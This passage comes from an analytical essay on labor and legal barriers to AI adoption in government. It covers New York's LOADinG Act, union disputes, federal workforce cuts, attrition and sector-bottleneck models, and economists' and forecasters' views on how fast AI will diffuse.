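Both times, the legislature repealed the human review and assessment rules before they took effect. In June 2025, a memo from New York State United Teachers (2025), the state's main teachers' union and a supporter of the law, described human review as already required, although the legislature had repealed that rule four months earlier.

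The Manhattan Institute sees this as a law on accountability turning into a law on jobs. That fairly describes the result but not necessarily what the unions wanted, since the teachers' memo supported the bill mainly because it would keep people in charge of decisions that can alter lives. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reports that Gonzalez blames Hochul for weakening the transparency rules. Impact assessments would also have given every agency extra work at once, whereas a ban on moving duties requires none on the day it starts. Olson's theory may explain the rest, because public employees have unions to defend the rules they care about, while people who may one day lose a benefit to a software error have no comparable organization.

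The extension greatly increased the number of people the law protects. In 2022 the state's municipalities and school districts outside New York City had about 452,000 full-time employees, over 60% of them in school districts, according to the Manhattan Institute. *Protecting Local Government Employees from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a flyer from the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), dates their protection from 19 December 2025. Hochul signed the last amendment in February 2026, but the legislature backdated it.

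### Which work the ban protects

The February 2025 text published by the New York State Senate bans any use of AI that results in the "transfer of existing duties and functions currently performed by employees" to an AI system. A separate clause bans dismissals and cuts in wages, benefits or non-overtime hours that result from AI.

If 20 of the 200 permit clerks in the earlier example resign or retire in a year, it is unclear whether the city could let software do their share of the work. Paul's *Protecting CUNY jobs from AI*, an article in the newspaper of the academic staff union at the City University of New York (CUNY), cites union sources who believe that public employers could still shrink through attrition. The Manhattan Institute disagrees. On its reading, the city could leave the 20 posts empty but could not give their work to software, because the other 180 clerks still process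 permits and so it remains a duty that employees currently perform.

If the unions are right, the law works much like the Postal Service's no-layoff clause, which delayed savings but did not keep machines out. The Manhattan Institute's reading would make the law stricter than the employment floors in Pieroni and Rossello Roig's model, because it would fix who does the work as well as how many people the agency employs. The statute does not define "displacement" or "duties", and no court or agency has interpreted either word.

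The clause on future duties would have gone further. Suppose the legislature created a new housing benefit. State employees ordinarily process benefit applications, so under the December 2024 text an agency would probably have had to hire people to process these too. Without the clause, the agency can argue that nobody currently does this work and give it to an AI system from the start, much as one Paris metro line opened without drivers.

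The law also covers fewer systems than its critics tend to suggest. The New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory*, the section of state law that also requires the public list, defines an AI system as one that may "directly impact the public". This means that it controls, materially affects or meaningfully influences activities that bear on people's safety, welfare or rights. The definition clearly covers software that scores applications for food benefits, but probably not a tool that sorts an agency's own travel receipts. It also excludes "basic automation" and systems that follow fixed rules, such as a program that sends a reminder when a form is late.

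Many uses fall in between. A caseworker might use a chatbot to draft a letter refusing a benefit, then correct and sign it. The caseworker makes the decision, but the draft may influence it. The Manhattan Institute expects agency lawyers to be cautious in such cases, because a wrong guess could bring a union complaint, while no one will notice any loss from avoiding the tool.

New York's job protections expire on 1 July 2028, whereas the hand-press rule at the Bureau of Engraving and Printing stayed in force until Congress removed it. To keep the protections, the unions will need a majority in both houses and the governor's signature. They may well succeed, since they got the law extended twice in 14 months, but the legislature will have to reconsider the protections after three years.

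### Has the ban stopped anything?

By September 2026 nobody had found a formal dispute under the act. The Manhattan Institute found none in court decisions, other public records or the rulings of the Public Employment Relations Board, which settles labor disputes in New York's public sector. Complaints to the board usually stay private until it decides them, often a year or more after filing, so some may be pending.

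An agency that drops an AI project to avoid a dispute would not appear in those records. The public list of AI systems is too incomplete to help. Zou reports that only 13 of about 100 state agencies listed anything in the first edition, in December 2025, and they listed 19 programs in total. The Department of Motor Vehicles left out the facial recognition it has used since 2010, and the State Police listed nothing.

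The gaps show that agencies have read the definition more narrowly than the Manhattan Institute expected. The state's technology office decided that none of the products the criminal justice agency used met the definition of AI. The same definition determines which systems the job protections cover, so an agency that lists a tool comes close to admitting that the ban applies to that tool. This gives agencies a reason to list fewer tools, though poor training and vague guidance could explain the gaps just as well.

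The ban hasn't kept AI out of local benefit offices either. At least seven county social services departments run chatbots to handle a surge in calls that followed changes to benefit rules. If county employees used to answer those calls, the chatbots would seem to violate the ban. The counties could reply that the extra calls are new work, or that answering questions doesn't decide anyone's benefits.

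New York agencies had shed many clerical jobs before the law existed. The Empire Center, a fiscally conservative think tank in Albany, counts 43,400 state office and clerical workers in 1988 and 14,700 in 2023, a fall of two-thirds. Employment in the three most common assistant roles fell from 10,300 to 6,800 between 2018 and 2023, or about 8% a year, similar to the decline of railway firemen after 1963. State and regional authorities also replaced about 2,000 toll collectors with automatic tolling within a decade. The Empire Center uses these figures to argue that the law will block a useful trend. They also show that the trend continued when public-sector unions had bargaining rights but no such statute, so the statute may have more effect than bargaining did.

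### What happened when nobody checked

The main argument for keeping public employees involved is that automated benefit systems have done serious harm. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system to accuse claimants of fraud, often without an employee looking at the case. The agency wrongly accused about 40,000 people, and some lost wages or tax refunds to penalties they did not owe. The state reviewed some 22,000 cases that the system had decided alone and found no fraud in 93% of them.

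Australia made a simpler mistake on a larger scale. From 2016 its welfare agency compared people's benefit claims with their annual tax records and spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The system would calculate an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight and demand money back for the months on benefits. Staff had previously checked mismatches with employers, but the new system left claimants to prove they did not owe the money. In 2020 the government agreed to repay about A$721 million.

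Supporters of the LOADinG Act campaigned partly on failures like these. Action Network's online petition, *Tell Hochul to sign the LOADinG Act*, cited benefit errors that had cost states millions to fix, racial bias in policing and the threat to state jobs. The Public Employees Federation represents 54,000 professional and technical workers in New York State. In a letter, its legislative director cited significant errors in existing AI systems and the risk of discrimination (Lyons, 2025).

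The Michigan and Australian systems mostly applied fixed rules to data rather than relying on modern AI, and New York's current definition excludes systems that only apply fixed rules. The December 2024 version would have covered both, because it included software that applies "predefined rules". It also required oversight by trained people with the power to overrule the software. New York has since repealed the part of the law that would have prevented a failure like Australia's, but kept the part that protects employees' work.

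A ban on moving duties still gives some protection against errors, because it keeps caseworkers in place who can notice them. But caseworkers also make mistakes, and American states paid about 11% of food benefits in the wrong amount in the 2024 budget year, under a system run mostly by people. Waiting three months for an overworked office to approve a claim also harms the person who needs the money. A rule that required a person to approve every refusal, but let software approve straightforward claims, would address the harm in Michigan and Australia while using much less staff time.

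Some union members have proposed roughly this division of work. Walker, in the Public Employees Federation's magazine, quotes members who welcome chatbots that shorten queues at state call centers but don't want AI to decide on unemployment insurance or parole. Elsewhere in the magazine, Walker reports that the union's president, Wayne Spence, says workers can no longer avoid AI, so the union must make sure that it protects them. These positions are more moderate than the statute, which also bans moving the call center's existing work to a chatbot that meets the definition.

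### Older contracts and new machines

Unions without a statute to rely on have turned to their contracts. The best-documented case is in Nassau County, on Long Island, where support staff in the district attorney's office had uploaded police records and court outcomes for ten years, usually at night and on overtime. A 2019 change in state law had greatly increased the amount of evidence that prosecutors had to process and share early. The office hired a company, SVAM, to automate the uploads. Newsday reported that it paid SVAM more than $440,000 between August 2023 and June 2024.

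On 26 September 2025 the CSEA filed a charge with the Public Employment Relations Board. The union acknowledged that the contract did not expressly forbid the system, but argued that the county had to negotiate before giving away work its members had always done. It asked for the system to stop and for the lost overtime pay. In October more than 200 people attended what the CSEA called a rally against the use of bots. The union's post advertising the rally, quoted in Long Island Press (2025), described both automation and subcontracting as ways of outsourcing its members' work.

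A union probably could not bring the same complaint under the LOADinG Act now, although the Manhattan Institute argues that it could because the law began covering counties after the charge. The CSEA's charge described "a robotic process", and software that copies records from one system to another by fixed rules probably counts as basic automation, which the law excludes. The law's clause on working hours also protects only non-overtime hours, and the Nassau staff lost overtime. The case is therefore better evidence of what ordinary bargaining law can do, in this instance against a modest tool that led to no dismissals.

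In Michigan, the dispute is over whether AI counts as subcontracting. The state's Civil Service Commission, which sets employment rules for about 50,000 state workers, created a task force on contracting in May 2026. Joseph Bellgowan of the union SEIU Local 517M argued that an AI system is a subcontractor if it does work a state employee would otherwise do. Agencies would then have to meet the state's outsourcing rules before using one. The only detailed account is the Mackinac Center's *Should government unions have the power to block AI?* (2026), a column by a free-market group that opposes giving unions that power.

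The union's argument is reasonable when a department pays an outside company to process claims, because the work leaves the department whether the company uses people or software. But taken literally, Bellgowan's definition would also count a spreadsheet as a subcontractor, since it does work that clerks used to do. The task force will have to distinguish between these cases.

Ontario's public-sector unions are trying to add AI protections to their contracts, with limited success so far. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) says it is raising AI in almost every negotiation. On 17 August 2026 an arbitration board settled a contract for 14,000 workers at 57 hospitals, where the law sends deadlocked talks to arbitration. OPSEU had asked for a clause requiring hospitals to tell it whenever they expected to use AI. The board refused, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public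 sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026), because it considered the contract's existing article on technological change broad enough to cover AI-related changes.

That ruling was only a partial defeat for the union. It did not get a warning about every use of AI, but the arbitrators confirmed that clauses written for earlier machines apply to AI too. CUPE, Canada's largest public-sector union, similarly advises local branches in its bargaining guide that no single AI clause can protect them and that they should review the whole contract, including any ban on contracting out.

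The academic union at CUNY has won a rule in its current contract that every course, whatever its format, must have a teacher of record who holds an instructional staff post. The university therefore can't offer a course taught only by AI, but the rule does not limit how many students one teacher may have or how much of the marking can be done by software. In a union survey of about 450 CUNY administrative staff, 21% said AI tools were already part of their duties, and 45% worried that they or their colleagues could lose their jobs to AI. People who worry about AI were probably more likely to answer.

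New York's unions want to be involved earlier. BillTrack50's *NY S10025* (2026) summarises a bill, introduced in April 2026 and still in committee in May, that would make state-level public employers notify unions at least 12 months before they start buying an AI system. The review that Atlantic dockworkers won for port equipment is shorter, at up to seven months plus a hearing. A crane chosen a year in advance would still be useful, but an AI system might be obsolete before the agency could start buying it. DC 37's *Making AI Work for Labor* (2026), from New York City's largest municipal union, asks members to report how AI has changed their jobs so that elected officials can hear individual stories as well as data.

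California enacted a law in 2026 that bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers (Dent 2026, *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*). This kind of rule is easy to confuse with these barriers, but it concerns how an employer decides on a dismissal, so a human manager could still choose to replace a team with software.

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026, according to Education Week. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. The bans don't apply to staff, and worries about how chatbots affect children's learning are enough to explain them. The LOADinG Act matters more for teachers' jobs in New York City, because its February 2026 text forbids the district from transferring the existing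 duties of teaching and supervisory staff to an AI system.

### The federal government without the barriers

If union contracts and job security were the main obstacles to AI in government, removing them should noticeably speed up adoption. The American federal government has come close to testing this. In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered an end to collective bargaining at most large departments, citing national security. Unions sued, but several agencies cancelled their contracts. The administration also pushed staff to leave, mainly by offering paid resignation, and the civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth within a year.

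Federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Growth was rapid, but no faster than before the cuts. The figures imply that agencies added about 1,400 uses in the year before the cuts, roughly tripling the total from about 720 to about 2,130, and about 1,500 in the year of the cuts.

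The comparison is rough. Agencies report their own uses, the government clarified its reporting guidance in both years, and the lists leave out AI deployed by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team. A count of uses also gives a small pilot the same weight as a system that handles millions of claims. Still, there is no sign that agencies suddenly adopted AI that the barriers had been holding back.

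The cuts may have done little for adoption partly because federal unions already had less power over technology than New York's. Federal law lets an agency refuse to bargain over the technology it uses, although it must negotiate how it treats the employees affected. Federal workers also cannot strike, and Congress sets most of their pay. The cuts therefore removed a fairly weak barrier, which makes them less useful for predicting what would happen if New York repealed the LOADinG Act.

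The other reason is that the cuts removed people whom agencies needed for AI. Just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical jobs that the government has advertised since 2016 mentioned AI, and it advertised at least a quarter of those AI jobs in 2024 or later. People hired that recently were often still on probation and easy to dismiss. Brookings could not establish how many of them the government lost. Since the start of 2025, the government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise.

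Brookings found several other causes of slow adoption in its interviews with federal technologists and in government records:

- Managers avoid risk, and pilots tended to spread only where a senior official had given staff explicit permission to experiment.
- Agencies start preparing budgets a year and a half before the money becomes available, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do and what it will cost.
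- Small agencies lack capacity. The 11 that reported in 2025 listed 60 uses between them, while the large agencies averaged 211 each.
- The public distrusts AI in government, and agencies have done little to reassure it. More than 85% of the deployed systems with a high impact on people lacked some of the risk information that the rules require.

Unions are not on this list, and fear of job loss appears only as a result of the cuts. Brookings suggests that by openly tying AI to staff cuts, DOGE may have made employees more hesitant to adopt tools that could have freed them from routine work.

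Nearly 60% of the federal AI uses with known status were still in the pilot stage or earlier. The OECD's figure for AI projects in the European public sector, where most employees kept their job protections, was 58%, though the similarity may be a coincidence because the two counts come from different years and use different definitions. Deloitte's survey found that private companies also struggle to get generative AI past the trial stage, so the federal results look more like a common difficulty with new software than an effect of job protection.

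### Attrition in Britain and a pilot in Pennsylvania

Britain has kept its civil service unions and is trying to use AI to shrink the workforce gradually. In March 2025 the government said it would cut departments' running costs by 15% by the end of the decade, and the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, expected about 10,000 jobs to go. Departments have relied mainly on leaving posts empty and paying staff who volunteer to leave, with compulsory redundancy as a last resort.

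In a British trial that the Manhattan Institute cites, 20,000 civil servants used a generative AI assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a working day of seven hours and 24 minutes. If 7% of staff leave in a normal year, a department that stopped hiring could turn the whole saving into lower staff costs within about a year, without dismissing anyone. A promise not to lay anyone off therefore costs the government very little when savings are of this size.

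The time saved may be less than people reported. A controlled study at the Department for Work and Pensions also found meaningful daily savings, mostly in searching, summarising and writing first drafts. But the Department for Business and Trade evaluated a similar assistant in 2025 and found no evidence that the time saved made its staff more productive. Minutes saved throughout the day are also hard to combine into a whole job, especially in small teams.

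Larger savings would have to come from redesigning services. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, estimate that 84% of the central government's complex but repetitive transactions, about 143 million a year, are highly automatable. Saving one minute on each would free about 1,200 person-years of work a year. Automating most of them would free far more, and attrition might then be too slow to reduce staff numbers to match. Britain has not yet had to choose between its preference for voluntary departures and savings on that scale.

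Pennsylvania has tried to address AI's effect on jobs before it becomes urgent. In 2024 it gave 175 employees in 14 agencies access to ChatGPT for a year, and they reported saving an average of 95 minutes on the days they used it. The state then set up a group with its public-sector unions to discuss its use of generative AI. New York's 2023–2026 contract with the Public Employees Federation created a similar committee.

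Pennsylvania's pilot gives defenders of the unions encouraging but thin evidence that employees who have a say will help a new tool spread. The employees estimated their own savings, and there was no comparison group. The pilot also put no jobs at risk, so it did not test whether employees would still cooperate if the state proposed leaving posts empty. The Postal Service's no-layoff promise is stronger evidence, because it accompanied machines that did replace labor. The unions read the LOADinG Act as offering something close to that promise, while the Manhattan Institute reads it as offering almost the opposite.

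## What does the record imply for forecasts of AI adoption?

New York's ban on moving public employees' duties to AI expires in 2028 unless the legislature renews it. Some forecasters expect AI to transform the economy within a few years, and others expect it to take decades. They disagree partly about how long rules like this last and how much they matter. The table collects the main contested cases from the earlier sections.

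| Case | Machine or method available | Adopted, or labor savings realised | What ended the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural mail delivery, United States | 1893 (first money for a trial) | 1902 (permanent) | Routes won Congress more votes than postmasters' jobs did |
| Power presses for American banknotes | 1878 | 1912 in part, 1923 without limits | Lack of space, a growing workload and an assurance of no dismissals |
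| Diesel engines without firemen | 1937 | After 1985 | Arbitration ordered by Congress, then attrition |
| United's 737s with two pilots | 1968 | 1981 | A presidential task force, as new aircraft were about to arrive |
| Driverless trains on Paris's Line 1 | 1983 (in Lille) | 2012 | A new driverless line first, then transfers and retirements |
| Computers in Indian banks | Mid-1960s (in insurance) | 1983 in small numbers, late 1990s widely | Extra pay and job guarantees, then competition from new private banks |
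| Sedasys sedation machine | 2009 (backed by an expert panel) | 2013, withdrawn 2016 | The regulator's approval, after which few hospitals bought it |
| US Senate elevators without operators | 1960s and 1970s | Not by 2013 | Nothing by then |
| New York subway trains without conductors | 1968 (in London) | Not yet | Nothing so far |

The gaps range from four years to about half a century, but their average would mean little because patents, engineering and cost explain much of the longer ones, and the list leaves out offices that adopted machines without opposition. The last column is more useful for forecasting. In five of the seven cases where the barrier ended, most of the affected workers could stay until they retired, moved to other work or left by choice. A forecast for a particular occupation can therefore start with whether the employer has enough growth or staff turnover to offer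 such terms. It also matters whether customers can switch to a new supplier that has no existing workforce to protect.

### Waiting for people to leave

If an employer promises not to dismiss anyone, attrition sets the pace of the savings. When a fraction q of the staff leaves each year and the employer hires no replacements, the share of posts still filled after t years is

(1 − q)^t

At 6% a year, half the posts are gone after about 11 years. The result is very sensitive to q:

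| Staff leaving each year | Half the posts gone after | 80% of the posts gone after |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 53 years |
| 6% | 11 years | 26 years |
| 9% | 7 years | 17 years |
| 40% | 1.4 years | 3.2 years |

The number of railway firemen fell by close to 9% a year, and AT&T reported turnover of up to 40% among its telephone operators. Secure public jobs usually have much lower turnover than telephone exchanges did in the 1920s. Turnover can rise as a workforce ages, and buyouts bring departures forward, but fewer people will give up a protected job if AI is also removing office jobs elsewhere.

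Attrition holds back savings only if AI can take over work faster than people leave. A model in Levy Yeyati's *Too fast to adjust* (2026) can be used to compare the two speeds. It assumes that AI eventually takes over 35% of all labor tasks, following an S-shaped adoption curve. On a slow path, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, and AI displaces 2.6% of the original workforce a year at the peak. On a fast path, adoption covers the same range in 4.4 years, and peak displacement is about 8.8% a year.

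Suppose a government agency followed these paths and lost 6% of its remaining staff each year. By the midpoint it would have cut about a sixth of its posts, so around 5% of the original posts would fall vacant in the following year. On the slow path, those vacancies would more than cover that year's cuts, and a promise of no dismissals would cost the agency almost nothing. On the fast path, the agency would have to break that promise or keep paying people whose work AI had taken over. The calculation assumes that people leave the jobs AI takes over, or that those who stay can learn new ones.

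### The cost of going too fast

Levy Yeyati built the model to study how the speed of displacement affects workers. Displaced workers queue for retraining, which has a limited number of places each year. Faster displacement makes the queue longer, and more people give up on retraining and leave the labor force, for instance by retiring or claiming disability benefits. AI eventually takes over the same amount of work on the model's slow and fast paths. With retraining capacity equal to peak displacement on the slow path, 8% of displaced workers leave the labor force permanently on that path, compared with 26% on the fast one.

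Faster adoption also brings the productivity gains forward. For the fast path to be worth it, AI would have to raise labor productivity by 7.2% between the start and full adoption. This assumes that the free time of people who leave work is worth 58% of what they would have earned. If only market output counts, the threshold is 12%. Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of the gain, 1.4%, 4.1% and 9.4%. Only the highest exceeds the first threshold, and none exceeds the second.

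Employers do not bear all the costs of adopting a technology quickly, which is a good economic argument for slowing it down. In the model, displacing one more worker at the peak of the slow path costs society about 2.5 years of average earnings, and more than half of that falls on other people in the queue. Displacing the same worker five years later would reduce the burden on others by almost two-thirds.

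The numbers depend heavily on assumptions, though. Nobody has measured the country's total retraining capacity, so Levy Yeyati tried a range of values. Doubling the capacity lowers the threshold from 7.2% to 3.4%. Assuming instead that AI takes over 25% of tasks rather than 35% lowers it to 3.8%. The two higher estimates of the productivity gain come from 2024 research, and the systems on sale now can do far more. The barriers described in earlier sections are also poorly suited to this problem, because they protect people in government, on the docks and in licensed professions, but not most office workers in private companies, who would fill much of the queue.

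### How a slow sector holds back the rest

Suppose one part of the economy is protected and its productivity stays the same, while in the open part AI makes each worker A times as productive. Let s be the protected part's share of the economy at the start. If the two parts complement each other, so that people want both and cannot easily replace one with the other, total output is multiplied by

1 / (s + (1 − s)/A)

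With A = 10, output rises 1.8-fold if half the economy is protected and 3.6-fold if a fifth is. However large A is, output can't rise more than 1/s-fold, which is 2-fold and 5-fold in these examples. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the similar example of an economy that produces only essays and buildings. AI that writes essays 100 times as fast may only double the size of that economy, because essays are a poor substitute for buildings.

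The formula assumes that workers stay where they are and that buyers can substitute to a limited extent. Technically, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, so if one kind of output becomes 10% more expensive relative to the other, people buy about 5% less of it relative to the other. Changing this assumption changes the answer more than any plausible change in A does:

| How buyers treat the two kinds of output (A = 10, workers stay put) | Output if s = 0.5 | Output if s = 0.2 |
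|---|---|---|
| Need them in fixed proportions | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Substitute a little (elasticity 0.5) | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Spend a constant share of income on each (elasticity 1) | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Treat them as interchangeable | 5.5 | 8.2 |

The gain also depends on whether workers can change jobs. If buyers need the two kinds of output in fixed proportions and workers can't move, there is no gain. If people whose work AI has taken over can move into the protected part, as when a hospital hires former accountants as care assistants, the gain returns to the 1.8-fold and 3.6-fold of the original formula. A licence that takes years to earn slows this movement, so it can hold back the economy even when it doesn't restrict the use of machines.

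The American figures give a rough upper limit for s. Government, licensed and unionised jobs make up 31% to 36% of the total, counting each job once. If s is a third, a tenfold gain elsewhere raises output 2.5-fold, and even an unlimited gain would raise it only threefold. The true s is probably well below a third, since many licensed workers already use AI and most of their tasks are not legally reserved for them. But parts of the economy with no protected jobs can be slow too.

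The slow part also grows as a share of spending, even though it never changes, because protected employers have to match what their workers could earn in more productive jobs. If s starts at 0.2, A is 10 and workers can move freely, protected services become ten times as expensive relative to everything else and end up with 71% of all spending. Economists call this the cost disease, after work by William Baumol and William Bowen in the 1960s.

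People will try hard to avoid a price like that. If they could get two-fifths of the protected services from unrestricted suppliers, s would fall from 0.5 to 0.3, and output would rise 2.7-fold instead of 1.8-fold. Indian bank customers did this when they moved to the new private banks, and people who ask a chatbot about their lease are doing it now. But a builder can't go to another city for a permit, and a Medicare patient can't choose a cheaper scan that no doctor has read. The ceiling therefore depends mostly on services that people must legally get from a protected supplier.

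### What the forecasters expect

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed the economy, and expect its large effects to take decades. They argue that a new method first has to become a useful product, then people have to decide to use it, and then organisations, laws and habits have to change around it, and that each stage has its own speed limit. In their newsletter of the same name, they add that many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI systems, and that some of them should lie there.

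Narayanan argues that slow institutions give people time to choose how to use AI. He is not defending the barriers, and his slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, advise policymakers to promote diffusion.

The economist Tyler Cowen puts more weight on the sectors that governments run or subsidise. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, starts from the cost disease. Slow, inefficient and often government-funded sectors already make up a large part of the economy, and Cowen does not expect them to adopt AI quickly or use it well. In Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), Cowen adds that the stronger AI becomes, the more it is limited by everything else, including energy, data, regulation and sluggish institutions. Likewise, in the sector model, a higher A brings output closer to a ceiling that depends only on s.

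New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) summarizes a keynote in which Cowen forecast that human bottlenecks would limit AI to raising annual growth from about 2% to about 2.5%. After 20 years, the economy would be about 10% larger than it would otherwise have been. In the sector formula, a ceiling that low would require more than 90% of the economy to be protected, so protected jobs alone cannot explain a forecast like Cowen's. Ordinary companies would also have to adopt AI slowly, as they did with telephones.

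Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. That estimate allowed for rules and habits that are slow to change. He listed elevators, nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but had less impact because of regulation or misplaced fear.

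The researcher Carl Shulman thinks competition between states will weaken the barriers. In a 2024 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that a country that kept AI and robots out of its economy would fall behind its rivals in wealth and military strength, so strict limits would last only if nearly all the major powers agreed to them. Russia's change of railway policy fits this argument, although it came only after defeat in the Crimean War. But a country can keep a strong army and competitive factories while its cities employ too many permit clerks, so rivalry between states would probably speed up AI adoption in weapons and industry long before it did so in city government.

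Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on AI forecasting before founding a company that aims to automate all work, expect slow automation but eventually very fast growth. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil thought that full automation of remote work was about 30 years away. They also expected the economy eventually to double every year or two, because AI workers can be copied as fast as people can build the hardware. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), they reviewed nine objections to the possibility of such growth, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive, but left open how strongly governments would regulate AI.

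In a December 2025 essay, *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term*, Patel called explanations based on slow diffusion "cope", a way of avoiding the fact that the models lacked the abilities to be widely useful. Patel then expected human-level AI in the next decade or two. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes a change of mind in the three months before November 2026. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was progress in mathematics, where AI went from barely solving school competition problems in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in the field, in 88 hours.

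Erdil has moved in the same direction, but less far. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. Erdil sees a 10% to 20% chance that AI will improve itself fast enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%.

### Better machines against firmer rules

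Most of these forecasters would agree that barriers delay modest improvements. They disagree about whether AI will be so much better than the alternative that it will spread despite any barrier. Patel's argument about missing abilities implies that it could be, because employers would rush to hire an AI that could really do a person's job. The December 2025 essay supports this with the researcher Steven Byrnes's comparison to skilled immigrants, who fit into an economy quickly, without waiting decades for it to reorganise around them.

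The comparison also shows that the argument fails where the law restricts who can do the work. An immigrant programmer can start work within weeks, but even a highly skilled immigrant surgeon may need years to get a licence. In Comin and Hobijn's model, regulation only adds to the cost of a new technology, so a big enough advantage always leads to adoption. But a law that reserves a task for licence holders, or a ban like New York's, makes using the technology illegal at any price. Its advantage can then help only by giving legislators a reason to change the law.

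Better AI may not persuade residents much in a case like the permit office. The 200 clerks cost each resident $12 a year, and the software in the earlier example already saved $10 of that, so even free and flawless software could save each resident only $2 more. Better software would also make permits faster, which might matter to more people than the money. But the clerks would have just as much reason to resist it.

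The strongest pressure could come from the open part of the economy. If AI and robots cut the time to build a house from a year to a month, a three-month wait for a permit would be longer than the construction itself. Olson's theory predicts that builders, who are few and well organised, would lobby hard for faster permits. Cowen's bottlenecks would then create opposition, but only where the delay costs a particular group a lot of money. People waiting for food benefits also suffer from slow offices but have no such lobby.

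AI adoption looks fast when measured by the number of users, but slower when measured by the share of work done with AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as spreading faster than the personal computer did, with at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems, although probably fewer than 10% of people use it in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise how little people used AI in August 2024, when a survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to such measures as a selective way of making adoption look slow. After two years of rapid progress, the survey is a poor guide to current use, but trying a tool is still different from relying on it. None of the barriers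 in the table would stop an employee from trying a chatbot, so a high number of users is weak evidence that protected offices have reorganised their work around AI.

### When the losses become visible

Barriers may also grow stronger as AI spreads, because job losses can lead to new rules. Congress took away the Post Office's power to revise rural routes soon after the first cuts, and the Atlantic dockworkers' leader used job losses in Los Angeles and Long Beach as an argument against automation elsewhere. Economists and forecasters, by contrast, often treat regulation as a fixed obstacle that technology gradually overcomes.

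*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on how politicians are reacting to AI. Chueri and Törnberg collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find the 5,317 that connected AI with work and to classify what each speaker proposed. In a sample of 538 speeches, the model's judgment of whether a speech was relevant matched a human coder's 97.8% of the time.

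So far, most politicians who discuss AI and work want more AI. Of the responses that speakers mentioned, 55.2% were about encouraging adoption and investment, 21.8% about regulation or restriction, 20.6% about training, and only 2.3% about compensating people who lose out. Conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties mostly described AI as an opportunity. So did the radical right, even though earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for it. Only the radical left consistently combined warnings about jobs with calls for restriction. The social democrats, traditional allies of the unions, leaned towards adoption. Parties in government were somewhat keener on AI than parties in opposition.

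When speakers asked for regulation, the most common topic was copyright and protection for artists and the media, with 36.1% of the mentions. Safeguards against job losses made up 27.2% of the mentions, or about 6% of all responses, so barriers that would keep an AI system out of a workplace were a small part of the debate.

Parliamentary attention to AI is growing, however. Between 2023 and early 2026, the share of parliamentary speeches mentioning AI or related technologies rose from 1.06% to 1.70%, and the share of those that connected AI with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Job displacement and lost income already make up more than half of the threats speakers describe. Chueri and Törnberg warn that visible job losses could change the pattern, for example by pushing the left towards restriction or giving the radical right a new cause.

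Chueri and Törnberg's study is also a poor guide to the kinds of barrier that have mattered most, because it covers debates in national parliaments, mainly in lower houses. New York's law came from the state legislature, the crane rules from a private contract and the limits on AI therapy from Illinois. Few speeches in Congress would have predicted any of them. If Olson was right, a lack of national debate may even help a small group that wants a narrow rule.

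It is more worrying for supporters of rapid adoption that compensation is rarely discussed. Guarantees, early retirement and extra pay ended most of the barriers in the table, and somebody has to agree to fund them. If politicians promote AI without offering displaced workers anything, those workers have more reason to ask for bans. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) warned of a stronger political backlash if people in the field simply accept that AI will do much of their work instead of setting boundaries.

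The speed of job losses will probably matter too, because workers have most influence while they are still numerous and organised. If AI replaces an occupation within four or five years, its members may have little time to win a protective rule, but they may well succeed if it takes 15. Rapid early replacement in a visible occupation could also alarm other groups, as the dock example suggests, and lead to barriers in places that AI has not yet reached.

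### Can barriers reach AI research?

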